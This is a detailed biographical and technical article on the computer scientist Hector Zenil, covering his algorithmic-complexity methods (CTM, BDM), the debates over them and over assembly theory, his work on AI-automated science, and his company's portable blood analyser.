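# Hector Zenil: career, research and public positions

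## Training in Mexico and France, and work for Wolfram Research

Hector Zenil is a mathematician and computer scientist who estimates how complex an object is from the short computer programs that could produce it. According to his website, he is an associate professor in healthcare and biomedical engineering at King's College London. His best-known method, which assigns complexity values to very short strings of data, dates from his doctoral years in France.

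### Education

Zenil earned his first degree, in mathematics, at the National Autonomous University of Mexico (UNAM). He dates his interest in neural networks to 2003, when he wrote his final-year work there on what such networks can and cannot compute. In 2005 he attended the summer school of Wolfram Research, the American company that makes the software Mathematica. Its founder, Stephen Wolfram, holds that scientists can learn a great deal by running many very simple programs and studying the results, and Zenil's later method closely follows this approach. The school's alumni page, Wolfram's *Hector Zenil*, records that he already had a place and a full scholarship for a doctorate at Université Paris 1 Panthéon-Sorbonne.

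In Paris he first took a master's degree in logic, which Paris 1 ran with the École normale supérieure and the French research council CNRS. *Affiliations*, Zenil's list of his posts and degrees, names Jacques Dubucs as supervisor. It gives no year for the degree but lists a master's and doctoral fellowship from the Mexican science council and the French education ministry for 2005 to 2011. It also lists two undated stays in the United States. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology he belonged to the payload team of the Mars Gravity Biosatellite, a NASA project on animal behaviour in low gravity. He wrote tracking software for the project, according to the Wolfram Physics Project's *Hector Zenil*. At Carnegie Mellon University he was a visiting scholar in the philosophy department.

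Zenil earned his first doctorate, in computer science, at Université de Lille 1 under Jean-Paul Delahaye. The laboratory's record lists his thesis, *Une approche expérimentale à la théorie algorithmique de la complexité* ("An experimental approach to the algorithmic theory of complexity"), under Zenil Chavez (2011) and dates it 21 June 2011. The jury included Gregory Chaitin, one of the founders of the theory, and Cristian Calude, who wrote a standard book on it. Most of the chapters are articles, on subjects as varied as ranking images by how long a computer takes to decompress them and looking for rule-like patterns in stock prices.

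The second doctorate, in philosophy, took four more years. Université Paris 1 Panthéon-Sorbonne's *Catalogue Philosophie* lists it under 14 November 2015, with Jean Mosconi as supervisor and the title "L'approche algorithmique de l'aléatoire peut-elle expliquer la nature organisée du monde ?" ("Can the algorithmic approach to randomness explain the organised nature of the world?"). Zenil had already worked on that question in Lille, where he and Delahaye ranked short binary strings by how often they occur in black-and-white images, human DNA and the contents of a hard disk, and compared the rankings with those from the output of simple abstract machines. The rankings correlated. Zenil took this as a hint that similar rule-following processes lie behind all of them, but he said he could give no definitive answer. The correlation is weak evidence, because long runs of one symbol are common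 in images and files for many ordinary reasons.

### Wolfram Research, Wolfram|Alpha and *Complex Systems*

Zenil's job at Wolfram Research overlapped with his studies. He joined as a research and development fellow in 2006, according to the company's biography of him, and also taught at the summer school. He gives his later title as senior research associate in special projects, in Stephen Wolfram's office.

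Part of this work went into Wolfram|Alpha, a service that computes answers to questions typed in ordinary language. The Wolfram Physics Project credits Zenil with helping to develop the service's computational linguistics, which turns a typed question into something a computer can evaluate. Zenil writes that he belonged to an original team of "about five people" and worked directly with Wolfram, and that their code "fuelled the first generation of modern chatbots" and later the first plugins OpenAI released. The claims about the team's size and the code's influence rest on his own account.

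Zenil remains connected to Wolfram through *Complex Systems*, the journal Wolfram founded in 1987. The journal lists Zenil as managing editor, a position he says he has held since 2017.

### Complexity, probability and compression

Zenil opens his Lille thesis by asking why thirty heads in a row would make anyone suspect a coin, when every sequence of thirty fair tosses has the same probability, one in 2^30. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Chaitin independently answered this in the 1960s. Thirty heads look suspicious because the sequence has a very short description, which a typical random sequence lacks.

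They made "description" exact by using the Turing machine, Alan Turing's abstract model of a computer. The machine has a tape of cells, each holding a symbol, and a head that reads and rewrites one cell at a time. At each step it is in one of a finite number of internal states. A fixed table of instructions determines, for each state and symbol, what the head writes, which way it moves and which state comes next. Turing proved that no general procedure can determine whether any given machine will eventually halt or run for ever. He also proved that some machines are universal, meaning they can imitate any other machine when given the right program.

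The algorithmic complexity of a string *s* is the length in bits of the shortest program *p* that makes a chosen universal machine *U* print *s* and halt:

C(s) = min { |p| : U(p) = s }

Fifty zeros have low complexity because "print fifty zeros" is a short program. Few strings can be shortened this much. Of all binary strings of a given length, fewer than one in 1,024 can shrink by more than ten digits. A string's complexity depends on the choice of *U*, but switching machines changes it by at most a fixed number of bits, whatever the string, because one can always write a translator from one machine's language to another's. This result is called the invariance theorem. The fixed number hardly matters for a string of a million digits, but for a string of ten digits it can be larger than the complexity being measured.

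Algorithmic probability starts from random programs. Suppose coin tosses supply the bits of a program, and the program then runs on *U*. The probability that *s* comes out is

m(s) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over all programs p that print s and halt

where no program may be the beginning of another, so that the probabilities never add up to more than one. Zenil illustrates the idea with a monkey at a keyboard. It has almost no chance of typing *Les Misérables* letter by letter, and a much better (though still tiny) chance of typing a program that prints the novel. Leonid Levin's coding theorem connects the two quantities:

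−log₂ m(s) = C(s) + O(1)

The strings with short programs are the ones that random programs print often. The term O(1) means that the two sides differ by at most a fixed number of bits, whatever the string.

Shannon entropy is an older and simpler measure. If the symbols in a source occur with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its entropy is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, which is highest when all symbols are equally common. It does not depend on how the data arose. The digits of π occur about equally often, so their entropy is close to the maximum, yet a short program can print any number of them. High entropy therefore does not imply high algorithmic complexity, although low entropy does imply low complexity.

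Researchers who wanted a practical estimate of complexity mostly used compression programs, since the length of a compressed file is an upper limit on the length of the shortest description. This works poorly for short strings, because a compressed file has a fixed overhead and a dozen digits contain too little repetition to offset it. In *A Review of Methods for Estimating Algorithmic Complexity*, Zenil (2020) gives an example with run-length encoding, which replaces each run of a digit with its count and the digit: 1112334 becomes 31122314, one digit longer than before. He also compares methods on 12-bit strings. Standard compressors sort them into two to four groups, so nearly all the strings tie, while his own method sorts them into 36.

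### The Coding Theorem Method

That method, the Coding Theorem Method (CTM), uses Levin's theorem in reverse to estimate a string's complexity from how often random programs print it. Delahaye and Zenil (2007), in *On the Kolmogorov-Chaitin Complexity for short sequences*, made a first attempt with all 4,096 two-state machines of one type and samples of the three-state ones. They stopped each machine after a set number of steps, cut the tape into short pieces and counted them. They did the same with cellular automata, which are rows of cells that change together according to their neighbours' values. The two rankings of four-digit strings nearly agreed, and they hoped to reach a definition of complexity for short strings "independent of any constant".

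The third chapter of the thesis, which is also Delahaye and Zenil's article *Numerical Evaluation of Algorithmic Complexity for Short Strings* (2011), replaces the samples and arbitrary time limits with a complete count. It takes every Turing machine with two symbols and up to four states, plus a halting state. A four-state machine has eight pairs of state and symbol, and 18 possible instructions for each: 16 that write a symbol, move left or right and pass to one of the four states, and two that write a symbol and halt. That makes 18^8 machines, or about 11 billion. Each starts on a blank tape, once with 0 as the blank symbol and once with 1, so that neither symbol has an advantage. (Symmetry let Zenil fill in the second set of results without running it.)

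The next problem is to determine which machines halt. For machines this small, the answer comes from a puzzle that Tibor Radó set in 1962. He asked for the "busy beaver", the machine with *n* states that runs longest on a blank tape before halting. No procedure can find this maximum running time for every *n*, but mathematicians had worked it out for up to four states. The four-state maximum is 107 steps, so a four-state machine still running after step 107 will never halt and can be left out of the count.

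| States | Different machines | Longest run before halting (steps) | Share that halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 1 | 33.3% |
| 2 | 10,000 | 6 | 30.4% |
| 3 | 7,529,536 | 21 | 28.5% |
| 4 | 11,019,960,576 | 107 | 27.1% |

When a machine halts, its output is the contents of the cells its head visited. The four-state calculation took about nine days on a laptop and produced 1,824 different strings, including every string of up to eight digits. A five-state calculation was not feasible at the time, because the record of 47,176,870 steps had not been proven to be the maximum and the calculation would have required some 53 trillion runs.

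The last step turns frequencies into bits. The string 000000 accounts for 0.0000351 of the outputs, about 35 in a million, and

−log₂(0.0000351) = 14.80 bits

By the same calculation, 010101, with a frequency of 0.0000150, has a value of 16.02 bits, and 000111, with a frequency of 0.00000624, has a value of 17.29 bits. Halving the frequency adds one bit. These frequencies are shares of the machines that halt, although the thesis defines them as shares of all machines. Using all machines would add about 1.9 bits to every value and leave the order unchanged. A true program length would be a whole number, but Zenil considers the fractional values an advantage because they produce fewer ties.

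He also writes that the results agree with intuition about what is simple and what is complex. They mostly do, with strings of a single repeated digit coming first at every length. But the table puts 000111 and its mirror image 111000 last among all 64 six-digit strings, behind irregular ones such as 001011. A person can easily describe 000111 as "three zeros, then three ones", but the values reflect what is easy for four-state machines, which have few resources for counting to three twice.

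Experiments can partly show how much the ranking depends on the choice of machine. Of the 128 strings that three-state machines produce, only 17 changed their relative order when Zenil moved to four states, and the rank correlation was 0.98. The two sets of machines are not fully independent, because the four-state set includes every three-state machine with an extra, unused state. Comparisons between quite different systems provide stronger evidence. In his 2020 review, Zenil reports that Turing machines, cellular automata and Post tag systems (which rewrite a string by deleting symbols at one end and adding them at the other) give similar rankings, with the closest agreement on the most frequent strings. Chaitin singled out this finding in his report on the thesis, writing that the theoretical hole turned out "in practice, not to be as serious as was previously assumed". Chaitin was an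 expert examiner, but he was also inclined in Zenil's favour, as Zenil calls him a mentor.

### Paul Vitányi's objections and Zenil's reply

The sharpest criticism came from Paul Vitányi of the Dutch research centre CWI and the University of Amsterdam, co-author of the standard textbook on Kolmogorov complexity. In *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*, Vitányi (2020) first explains why no program can compute the complexity of every string. If one could, another program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first one whose complexity is at least a million bits. Apart from a fixed search routine, that second program would need only the number one million, which takes about 20 bits to write down. A string that supposedly has no description under a million bits would then have a very short one, which is a contradiction for a large enough number.

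One can still approximate the value from above by running all programs up to a certain length for longer and longer and recording the length of the shortest one that has printed the string so far. This estimate falls towards the true value, but there is no general way to tell when it has reached it. However long one waits, and whatever margin one fixes in advance, the error still exceeds that margin for infinitely many strings.

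Vitányi acknowledges that none of this rules out correct values for a few short strings. His case against CTM rests on two further points. First, the invariance theorem holds only for universal machines that are also "optimal", a condition Zenil and his co-authors had left out. Vitányi's counterexample is a machine that accepts a program only if it is written out twice in a row. This machine is still universal, but it doubles the complexity of every string, so the difference is not bounded by any constant. Second, the proof of the coding theorem uses an elaborate decoding machine, and describing that machine adds a constant to the theorem's O(1) term. Vitányi estimates this constant at well over 100 bits, while the complexities in the experiments are mostly below 20. He concludes that the approach, as it stands, is "only suggestive and can not be proved correct".

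In the thesis, Zenil answered the second point by saying that the constant is common to all values and so should not affect their order. The theorem does not support this, because it only limits the gap between −log₂ m(s) and C(s), and the gap can vary from string to string within that limit. In Zenil's table, 000000 and 000111 differ by only 2.49 bits, so a bound of 100 bits allows their true order to be the reverse. The theorem also does not cover the use of CTM to estimate algorithmic probability, since CTM counts every four-state machine once, whereas algorithmic probability weights each program for a universal machine by its length.

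Zenil replied in the same journal, *Entropy*, within the year. He concedes that CTM does not prove that its reference machine is optimal, that the constant is under control or that its rankings are robust. It assumes the first two and tests the third. He then criticizes the alternative, compression programs, which Vitányi had used for years on the assumption that natural data contain no "complicated mathematical constructs" such as π. In Zenil's view, this gives up what distinguishes algorithmic complexity from Shannon entropy. He points out that compressors have additive constants too, and that they miss any pattern that does not show up as repetition. The other methods Vitányi recommends include algorithms that produce a short list of programs guaranteed to contain one close to the shortest. Zenil answers that nobody had yet made them work on real data.

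As a consistency check, he also compared each string's CTM value with the number of instructions used by the smallest machine that prints it. The CTM value rises with the number of instructions, from 2.5 bits for strings that need one to 37.6 bits for those that need ten. This shows that frequent outputs come from small machines, as expected from the coding theorem. However, both measures come from the same family of machines, so the check cannot show whether another family would give the same values.

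Vitányi establishes that CTM values carry no error bound and that no known theorem supplies one for strings this short, but he does not show that the rankings are wrong. In his review, Zenil makes a good case that compressors are useless on very short strings and that several simple models of computation rank the most frequent strings alike. That can be enough to compare short sequences under one stated convention, but it does not justify calling 14.80 bits the algorithmic complexity of 000000. Zenil's later Block Decomposition Method uses the same CTM tables to handle longer data. It is still unexplained why such different models agree. Zenil suspects that most "natural" universal machines are optimal or nearly so, but he allows that the models researchers find natural may share a bias that makes their results look alike.

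## Research posts at Sheffield, Oxford and Karolinska Institutet

Zenil's first post in Britain was at the University of Sheffield's Behavioural and Evolutionary Theory Lab, according to King's College London's *Dr Hector Zenil*. Zenil says he was a research associate in behavioural complexity there. He gives no dates for Sheffield or the next two posts, but other records narrow them down. He won an image competition at Sheffield's Kroto Research Institute in 2011, and in 2012 he published a paper with James Marshall, a Sheffield computer scientist.

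Zenil was a senior researcher in the Structural Biology Group of Oxford's computer science department. According to his profile on the data-sharing site Synapse, *Hector Zenil (algomaster)*, he was also a John Templeton Foundation fellow and a principal investigator at Oxford. The department's list of his publications ends in 2015. He later worked with Peter Minary of Oxford, using complexity estimates to predict where DNA winds around proteins to form nucleosomes.

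By 2013 he was publishing with Narsis Kiani and Jesper Tegnér, his main collaborators at Karolinska Institutet, the medical university in Stockholm. He began there as a postdoctoral researcher and was an assistant professor by about 2016. The Synapse profile that gives this title lists as newly accepted a paper that *Nature Methods* published that year. He led the Algorithmic Dynamics Lab, which grew out of Tegnér's Unit of Computational Medicine, according to Karolinska Institutet's *Algorithmic Dynamics Lab*. Zenil's 2019 slides, *Algorithmic Information Dynamics*, still list the lab as his affiliation, alongside his company. The 2023 textbook by Zenil, Kiani and Tegnér, *Algorithmic Information Dynamics*, names both Zenil and Kiani as the lab's leader. Karolinska's page on the lab now names only Kiani in its title.

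The largest grant on Zenil's list is 3.69 million Swedish kronor (about half a million dollars) from the Swedish Research Council. The John Templeton Foundation gave $180,000 for a project on complexity measures in evolving networks, and the Foundational Questions Institute gave $40,000 as part of its support between 2012 and 2014. Zenil reported these amounts himself, but the textbook acknowledges all three funders.

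### Random-looking sequences and age

The Coding Theorem Method (CTM) suits data that are too short for compression programs. Psychologists often collect such data by asking people to make up a random sequence, which requires attention and the suppression of habits. In *Human behavioral complexity peaks at age 25* (2017), Nicolas Gauvrit, Zenil and three colleagues gave five short tasks of this kind to 3,429 people aged 4 to 91. In one task, participants wrote down twelve imaginary coin tosses that should look random to somebody else. In others, they made up rolls of a die or guessed cards from a shuffled pack. The researchers then estimated the algorithmic complexity of each answer.

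Average complexity rose through childhood, peaked at around 25 and declined clearly from about 60. Answering questions from the public in *PLOS Science Wednesday*, Zenil called the effect "noticeable but not dramatic" and said that at about 65 people return to the level they had at 16. The study compared different people at different ages, so some of the curve could reflect differences between generations.

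### The Block Decomposition Method

CTM has values only for objects that small Turing machines actually print, which in practice means strings of about a dozen digits. The Block Decomposition Method (BDM), which Zenil and four co-authors set out in full in 2018, extends these values to larger objects. It cuts the object into blocks, looks up each distinct block in the CTM table and adds a small charge for repeats:

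BDM(X) = Σ [ CTM(rᵢ) + log₂ nᵢ ], summed over the distinct blocks rᵢ

Here nᵢ is the number of times block rᵢ occurs. The formula uses its logarithm because an instruction to print the block nᵢ times includes the block only once, plus about log₂ nᵢ bits for the number.

Take the 24-digit string 010101 010101 010101 000111, cut into blocks of six. In Zenil's table of four-state machines, 010101 has a CTM value of 16.02 bits and 000111 a value of 17.29. The first block occurs three times and the second once, so

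BDM = (16.02 + log₂ 3) + (17.29 + log₂ 1) = 17.60 + 17.29 ≈ 34.9 bits

Without the discount for repeats, the four blocks would total 65.4 bits. For a network, the method cuts the adjacency matrix into small squares. This matrix is a square table with a 1 wherever two nodes are linked and a 0 elsewhere.

The result depends on where the cuts fall. Suppose the digits 000000111111 form a ring. Cutting it one way gives 000000 and 111111, at 14.80 bits each, or 29.6 in total. Moving the cuts three places gives 000111 and 111000, which total 34.6 bits, a sixth more for the same ring. Zenil and colleagues discuss remedies in the textbook, such as overlapping blocks and wrapping the edges round, but each is another convention the user has to choose.

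BDM also misses patterns longer than a block, because it ignores the order of the blocks. There are only 4,096 different blocks of twelve binary digits, and once a long string contains all of them, only their counts can change the value. Shannon entropy computed on blocks uses the same counts, and the textbook has a section on BDM's worst-case convergence towards entropy. The binary digits of π therefore get about the same value as coin tosses, although π is Zenil's own example of what compression programs miss. For very long random strings, BDM also falls far below the true complexity, because it grows only with the logarithm of the length, while the true complexity grows in proportion to the length. So BDM adds something to entropy mainly inside the blocks, where it relies on CTM, which has no known error bound.

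### Algorithmic Information Dynamics

Zenil's group uses BDM mostly to compare an object with slightly altered copies of itself. This is Algorithmic Information Dynamics (AID). Karolinska Institutet credits Zenil, Kiani and Tegnér with introducing it, while Zenil writes on his website that "I introduced the field". For a network G the procedure runs as follows:

1. Estimate the complexity C(G) of the whole network with BDM.
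2. Delete one element *e*, which can be a link or a node, and estimate the complexity again.
3. Record the difference, I(e) = C(G) − C(G without e).
4. Put the element back and repeat for every other element.
5. Rank the elements by their differences.

A ring of nodes, for example, has a very short description, but an extra link across the middle is an exception that the description has to mention. Deleting the extra link makes the network simpler, so that link's difference is positive. Deleting a link of the ring itself creates a second exception, so the exact complexity goes up and the difference is negative. In the ranking, elements with large positive differences look like noise or the product of another process, while those with negative differences belong to the main pattern.

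In *Causal deconvolution by algorithmic generative models* (2019), Zenil, Kiani, Allan Zea and Tegnér applied this to objects produced by several mechanisms together. Parts with a common origin should change the estimate by similar amounts, so grouping elements by their effect should separate the mechanisms. They tested the method on strings, images, networks and cellular automaton diagrams, and reported that it separated the components without training examples. They described the paper as mostly a conceptual contribution. Artificial examples are useful as a first test because the right answer is known, but they cannot show how the method performs on noisy biological data.

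The word "causal" also needs qualifying, because deleting a link from a table of data is different from blocking an interaction in a cell. AID can identify links that fit a simple rule badly, and a biologist could then test those first. Its results are evidence about causes only on the further assumption that the simplest description of the data resembles the process that produced them. Zenil and Delahaye made a similar assumption in Lille when they took shared rankings of strings as a hint of shared processes.

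### A graph with two entropies

Zenil often explains his distrust of entropy with a graph that he and Kiani programmed on a train from Gothenburg to Stockholm. A single line of code generates the graph. It starts with two linked nodes, and at each step it finds the largest number of links that any node has, *m*. It then connects node *m* + 1 to the nodes after it until that node has *m* + 1 links. Node 1 ends up with one link, node 2 with two, node 3 with three, and so on indefinitely.

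The list of how many links each node has is enough to rebuild this graph, and so is its adjacency matrix. Apart from a tail of unfinished nodes, every number on the list is different, so the list's entropy is nearly as high as possible. Zenil gives the matrix's entropy as almost the lowest possible. A measure of the graph's structure should not change this much when only the notation changes. The graph's true algorithmic complexity would hardly change, because a short program can translate one description into the other.

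Even the low entropy value depends on how one counts. The 1s in each row of the matrix form one unbroken run, so counting patterns of neighbouring cells gives a low entropy. But in a large graph about 12% of the cells are 1s, so counting single cells gives roughly half a bit per cell, well above zero.

Zenil (2017), in *Philosophy of Information*, concluded that his field should leave Shannon's theory behind, and that giving up on algorithmic measures because they can't be computed exactly "embraces defeat". The graph supports a narrower conclusion. Entropy is a property of a probability distribution, and a single graph has no distribution until somebody chooses what to count, so anyone who reports a graph's entropy has to say which features they counted. The same caution applies to BDM, which also starts from one particular matrix, and the textbook acknowledges that its complexity values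 for graphs can depend on how the graph is written down.

### The dispute over assembly theory

Since 2022 Zenil has used these ideas against assembly theory, whose best-known proponents are the chemist Leroy Cronin of the University of Glasgow and the physicist Sara Walker of Arizona State University. Walker and Zenil co-authored a 2017 paper on open-ended evolution. The theory scores an object by its assembly index, the smallest number of joining steps that can build it from basic parts, where a step may reuse anything already built. The string zbzbzc takes four steps: join z and b, join two copies of zb, add z, and add c. The string zzzbbc takes five because it has no repeated piece to reuse.

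For molecules, the steps are the making of bonds. The theory combines each molecule's assembly index aᵢ with its copy number nᵢ, the number of identical copies in a sample of N objects:

A = Σ e^(aᵢ) · (nᵢ − 1)/N

A molecule that occurs only once adds nothing. Assembly theory's central conjecture is that only life, or evolution more generally, produces many copies of complex molecules. Kempes, Lachmann and colleagues, including Walker and Cronin, report in *Assembly theory and its relationship with computational complexity* (2025) that in experiments so far, molecules with an assembly index above 15 have come only from living samples.

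#### The case that it is compression

Zenil and his co-authors object that the assembly index is an old idea under a new name. *On the Salient Limitations of the Methods of Assembly Theory* (Uthamacumaran, Abrahão and colleagues), a 2022 preprint published in *npj Systems Biology and Applications* in 2024, compared the index with standard compression programs. Cowing's (2022) summary gives a correlation of 0.90 with run-length encoding and 0.896 with Huffman coding, which assigns short codes to common symbols. The group also reported that ordinary compression separated organic from inorganic compounds at least as well as the index did.

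In the second 2024 paper, *Assembly Theory is an approximation to algorithmic complexity based on LZ compression* (*PLOS Complex Systems*), Abrahão, Hernández-Orozco and colleagues make the argument mathematically. They point out that a program can carry out every building process the theory allows, so the index is another upper estimate of algorithmic complexity. They class it with the Lempel–Ziv (LZ) compression methods, used in ZIP files, which replace repeated passages with references to earlier ones. They conclude that the index amounts to entropy, since LZ methods approach Shannon entropy on long data.

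In *Assembly Theory Reduced to Shannon Entropy and Rendered Redundant*, Ozelim, Uthamacumaran and colleagues (2024) added that molecular length alone explains the separation of organic from inorganic compounds, and that the assembly theorists did not control for it. They also call the index a special case of BDM, which also counts repeated blocks. This is true at most of the general idea, since the two measures usually give different numbers. BDM in its basic form counts repeats among blocks that the user has cut in advance, whereas the index requires a search through every way of building the object, including parts within parts.

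#### The reply

Kempes and colleagues answer with counterexamples. The strings zbzbzc and zzzbbc contain the same letters in the same numbers, so their letter entropy and Huffman code length are identical, yet their assembly indices are four and five. A string of one repeated letter can double in length with every assembly step, but with LZW, a common LZ method, its length grows only roughly as the square of the number of steps. They also compared the index with LZW on rearrangements of a single 16-letter string, which fixes both the length and the mix of letters, and found a correlation of only 0.25.

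In their most general argument, Kempes and colleagues prove that finding the assembly index of strings is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for thousands of other problems that seem to have none. LZ compression and entropy are fast to compute, so they can't return the exact index in every case unless all those problems have fast methods too. This rules out the fast compressors that people use, but the index could still be the result of an ideal, slow compressor, and Kempes and colleagues accept that possibility.

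They also deny that algorithmic complexity is the right standard. A polymer whose units spelled out the first hundred digits of the number *e* would have low algorithmic complexity, because a short program can print those digits. But before life existed there was no computer to run the program, and chemistry would have had to assemble the polymer piece by piece, like any random chain of that length. This is a strong objection to using Zenil's preferred measure to judge how likely a molecule is to form by chance, but it doesn't affect whether the index itself is a form of compression.

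#### Exchanges in 2026 and a possible test

Later work has largely settled the mathematics. *Computational Complexity of Determining the Assembly Index* (2026) proves that the index of a string equals the size of its smallest "straight-line program", a list of instructions that each join two pieces already available. Computer scientists had studied such programs for decades as a form of compression. In *Assembly Theory and the Smallest Grammar Problem*, Bieniawski (2026) uses this result to argue against Zenil's group. A row of 64 zeros and the sequence 012 repeated nine times both have an index of 6, while LZD, an LZ method, gives them 18 and 11. Reversing a string can change its LZD value but never its index. Bieniawski defends assembly theory but grants that the index is a loose upper limit on algorithmic complexity.

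Zenil's side is therefore right that the index measures a kind of compression, but wrong that it is identical to LZ compression or entropy. Much of the dispute came from the word "equivalent", which his group uses to mean that the measures converge as strings grow very long, while Kempes and colleagues use it to mean that the measures give matching values for each object. Molecules are small, so convergence for very long strings is of little use in describing them, much as Levin's coding theorem is of little use for six-digit strings. According to Zenil's publication list, he and six co-authors repeated the charge in *npj Complexity* in 2026, now writing in the title that assembly theory "collapses to dictionary compression".

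The correlations depend heavily on what the researchers hold constant. LZD and the index had a rank correlation of 0.996 in Bieniawski's set of the most complex binary strings, but this fell to about zero after he corrected for length. On 25 binary strings that all had 30 digits but differed in their balance of zeros and ones, the correlation was 0.90. So length and the mix of symbols explain much of the agreement. *Assembly Spaces* (2026), which sets out the theory's formal definitions, itself uses an LZ-based method to find a lower limit for the index when exact calculation would take too long.

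Whether the index detects life better than simpler measures remains an empirical question. Kempes and colleagues expect it to produce fewer false alarms and fewer misses than compression. They argue that mass spectrometry, nuclear magnetic resonance and infrared measurements all give the same index for a molecule, while a compressor's result changes with the notation used to write the molecule down. Zenil's group expects no advantage once length is taken into account. A fair test would use unlabelled living and non-living samples with molecules of similar size, and would fix the notation, compressors and thresholds beforehand. If the index classified the samples more accurately than both compression and size, Zenil's claim that it is redundant would fail for life detection, the use that matters most.

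The conjecture about life can be tested separately, since a single non-living process that made many copies of a high-index molecule would refute it. Ozelim and colleagues write that two independent groups have already shown that the proposed threshold is false. Kempes and colleagues reject one attempted refutation because it relied on idealized unit cells (the repeating units of crystals), whereas those in real materials have defects and so are not identical copies.

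## The Alan Turing Institute, Oxford Immune Algorithmics and King's College London

Zenil founded Oxford Immune Algorithmics, a blood-testing company, in 2018, towards the end of his time at Karolinska. He then held two research posts in Britain while building the company. He was a senior researcher in the machine learning group of Cambridge's Department of Chemical Engineering and Biotechnology, and a senior researcher and policy adviser on AI for scientific discovery at the Alan Turing Institute in London, the national institute for data science and AI. He gives no dates for either post. A profile titled *Hector Zenil* on Coursalytics, a course directory, dates the Turing post from 2021. The Cambridge post had begun by May 2024, when Zenil mentioned it on his website.

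Zenil says the US Office of Naval Research backed his work at the Turing. He later became an independent adviser to BridgeAI, a programme run by the government agency Innovate UK to help businesses adopt AI. In May 2026 his King's College London profile still listed him as affiliated with the Turing through BridgeAI. By November 2026 his website listed the institute, including its defence and national security group, among his former affiliations. Either the link ended between those dates or the King's profile was out of date.

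### Automating scientific discovery

Zenil's main co-author on this subject is Ross King, a computer scientist who also worked in the Cambridge department. King is known for Adam, a laboratory robot that he and his colleagues described in 2009. Adam's software formed hypotheses about which yeast genes were responsible for particular enzymes. The robot then grew yeast strains to test them, and the software used the results to choose further experiments without human intervention, a process called a closed loop.

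Zenil, Ross King and 18 co-authors argue for a much broader version in *The future of fundamental science led by generative closed-loop artificial intelligence*, a 2023 preprint that *Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence* published in 2026. They write that AI has contributed less to fundamental science than to technology, partly because good scientific data are hard to obtain. They want systems that generate their own hypotheses and explore possible explanations freely, including ones human scientists would not think to try. They also expect automation to make findings easier to replicate. They think language models could supply some of the ideas, but want to combine them with methods for analysing causes and discovering models. Zenil intends Algorithmic Information Dynamics to fill that role.

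Systems that automate science differ in how much of the work they do. A program that ranks drugs for a chemist to test automates one step. Adam automated a whole cycle, but its builders chose the question, the organism and the kinds of experiment it could run. In 2023 Zenil and Ross King contributed two chapters to an OECD book on AI in science. *A framework for evaluating the AI-driven automation of science*, one of the two, addresses how to judge such systems.

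*Scientific Hypothesis Generation by a Large Language Model* (2025), by Abdel-Rehim, Zenil and colleagues, including Ross King, argues that a language model's invented statements, a serious fault in most uses, can be valuable in science as new hypotheses, provided that somebody tests them. The researchers asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, for pairs of approved non-cancer drugs that might work together against a line of breast cancer cells while sparing a line of non-cancerous breast cells. Of the 12 pairs they tested, three had higher synergy scores than the pairs used as positive controls. Synergy means that two drugs do more together than their separate effects would predict. The researchers then gave GPT-4 these results and asked for new pairs. Three of the four new pairs they tested showed synergy.

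The experiment supports the argument on a small scale. GPT-4 produced ideas worth testing and could take results into account, although 16 pairs are too few to show that feedback improved its suggestions. The researchers set the goal and chose the cells, so the model performed only one part of the loop. Drugs that work on cells in a dish often fail in patients. The defence of invented statements depends on a cheap and reliable test, which a laboratory has for drug pairs but many fields lack for their theories.

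### The company and its origins

Oxford Immune Algorithmics Ltd, which trades as Algocyte, aims to monitor people's health through frequent blood tests that software interprets. It was incorporated on 25 September 2018 and has an address in Reading, according to Endole's *Oxford Immune Algorithmics Ltd*, a copy of company register data. Zenil and Jesper Tegnér, his collaborator from Karolinska, are directors. Zenil and a company called Medtechai Inc. are the two parties with significant control. Zenil describes himself as sole founder and chief executive. In January 2026, the company's staff page named Michelle Lea as chief executive and Zenil as chief visionary officer, so he seems to have become chief executive later that year.

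Estimates of the company's funding vary. Creative Destruction Lab, a start-up programme the company completed, put the total at about $8 million in its April 2024 profile, *Hector Zenil*. The longevity site Live Forever Club gives more than $10 million, including £5.1 million raised in 2022. Both figures probably come from the company. According to Endole, the company had 12 employees and £372,000 in the bank at the end of 2024, down from about £653,000 a year earlier. These accounts may leave out money held by its operations abroad, but they suggest the company had spent most of what it raised. It issued new shares three times in 2025.

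Zenil has changed his account of the company's origin. In May 2024 he called it "an AI spinout from the University of Oxford", as Lawrence (2023) had on the technology news site Tech.eu. He now calls it a spin-out from King's College London that was "further developed in the Cambridge ecosystem and originally incubated by Oxford". In March 2026 the British Society for Research on Ageing, of which he was a trustee, still described it as an Oxford spin-out.

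The universities use "spin-out" more narrowly. In *Companies formed*, Oxford University Innovation, the university's commercial arm, describes spin-outs as companies based on research "generated within and owned by the University of Oxford". It separates these from start-ups founded through its Incubator. King's College London describes itself as an active shareholder in its spin-outs under its revised rules.

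The best-supported description of the company's early years is "incubated by Oxford", which appears in *Oxford Immune Algorithmics* (2020), by the German start-up programme SpinLab, and on the company's project page at UK Biobank, the British health database. The company cannot have begun at King's in the ordinary sense, since Zenil was at Karolinska in 2018, but a later licence or shareholding could still connect it to King's. Neither university is listed as having significant control, but that normally requires more than a quarter of the shares or votes, so a university could still be one of the company's 32 shareholders.

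### The PROXIMA blood analyser

The company's main product is the Algocyte PROXIMA, a portable analyser that it launched at the Royal Society of Medicine in London on 29 June 2026. The device performs a full blood count, a common test that measures haemoglobin and counts red cells, platelets and the different kinds of white cell. It needs only a finger-prick sample and connects to a phone. One type of sensor takes microscope images of the cells, and another measures how the sample interacts with light of different wavelengths. Long (2026) reports in *AI-enabled blood analyser for home health monitoring revealed at historic venue* that neural networks analyse the data and that the software compares the two sensors' signals as a check.

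LabMedica's *Ultra-Portable Device Enables Finger-Prick Blood Testing at Home* (2026) reports 12 markers, while Clinical Lab Products reports 13 and says some results, such as haemoglobin, can take as little as five minutes. Zenil suggests using the device for people on chemotherapy or on clozapine, an antipsychotic that can cause a dangerous fall in white cells. Both groups need regular blood counts, and a reliable test near home would save them many journeys.

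The company announced that PROXIMA has the UKCA mark, which a medical device needs for sale in Great Britain unless it has a recognised European equivalent. The announcement places it in the general class of laboratory-type tests. Manufacturers declare their own compliance for this class, but an outside body must review tests that patients use on their own. PROXIMA's stated users are nurses, GPs, pharmacists and care-home staff, so headlines about testing "at home" suggest a wider use than the mark covers. Imperial College London's *Idea to Adoption Full Resource* explains that manufacturers must also register devices with the medicines regulator, the MHRA, before selling them. None of the launch reports cites a registration.

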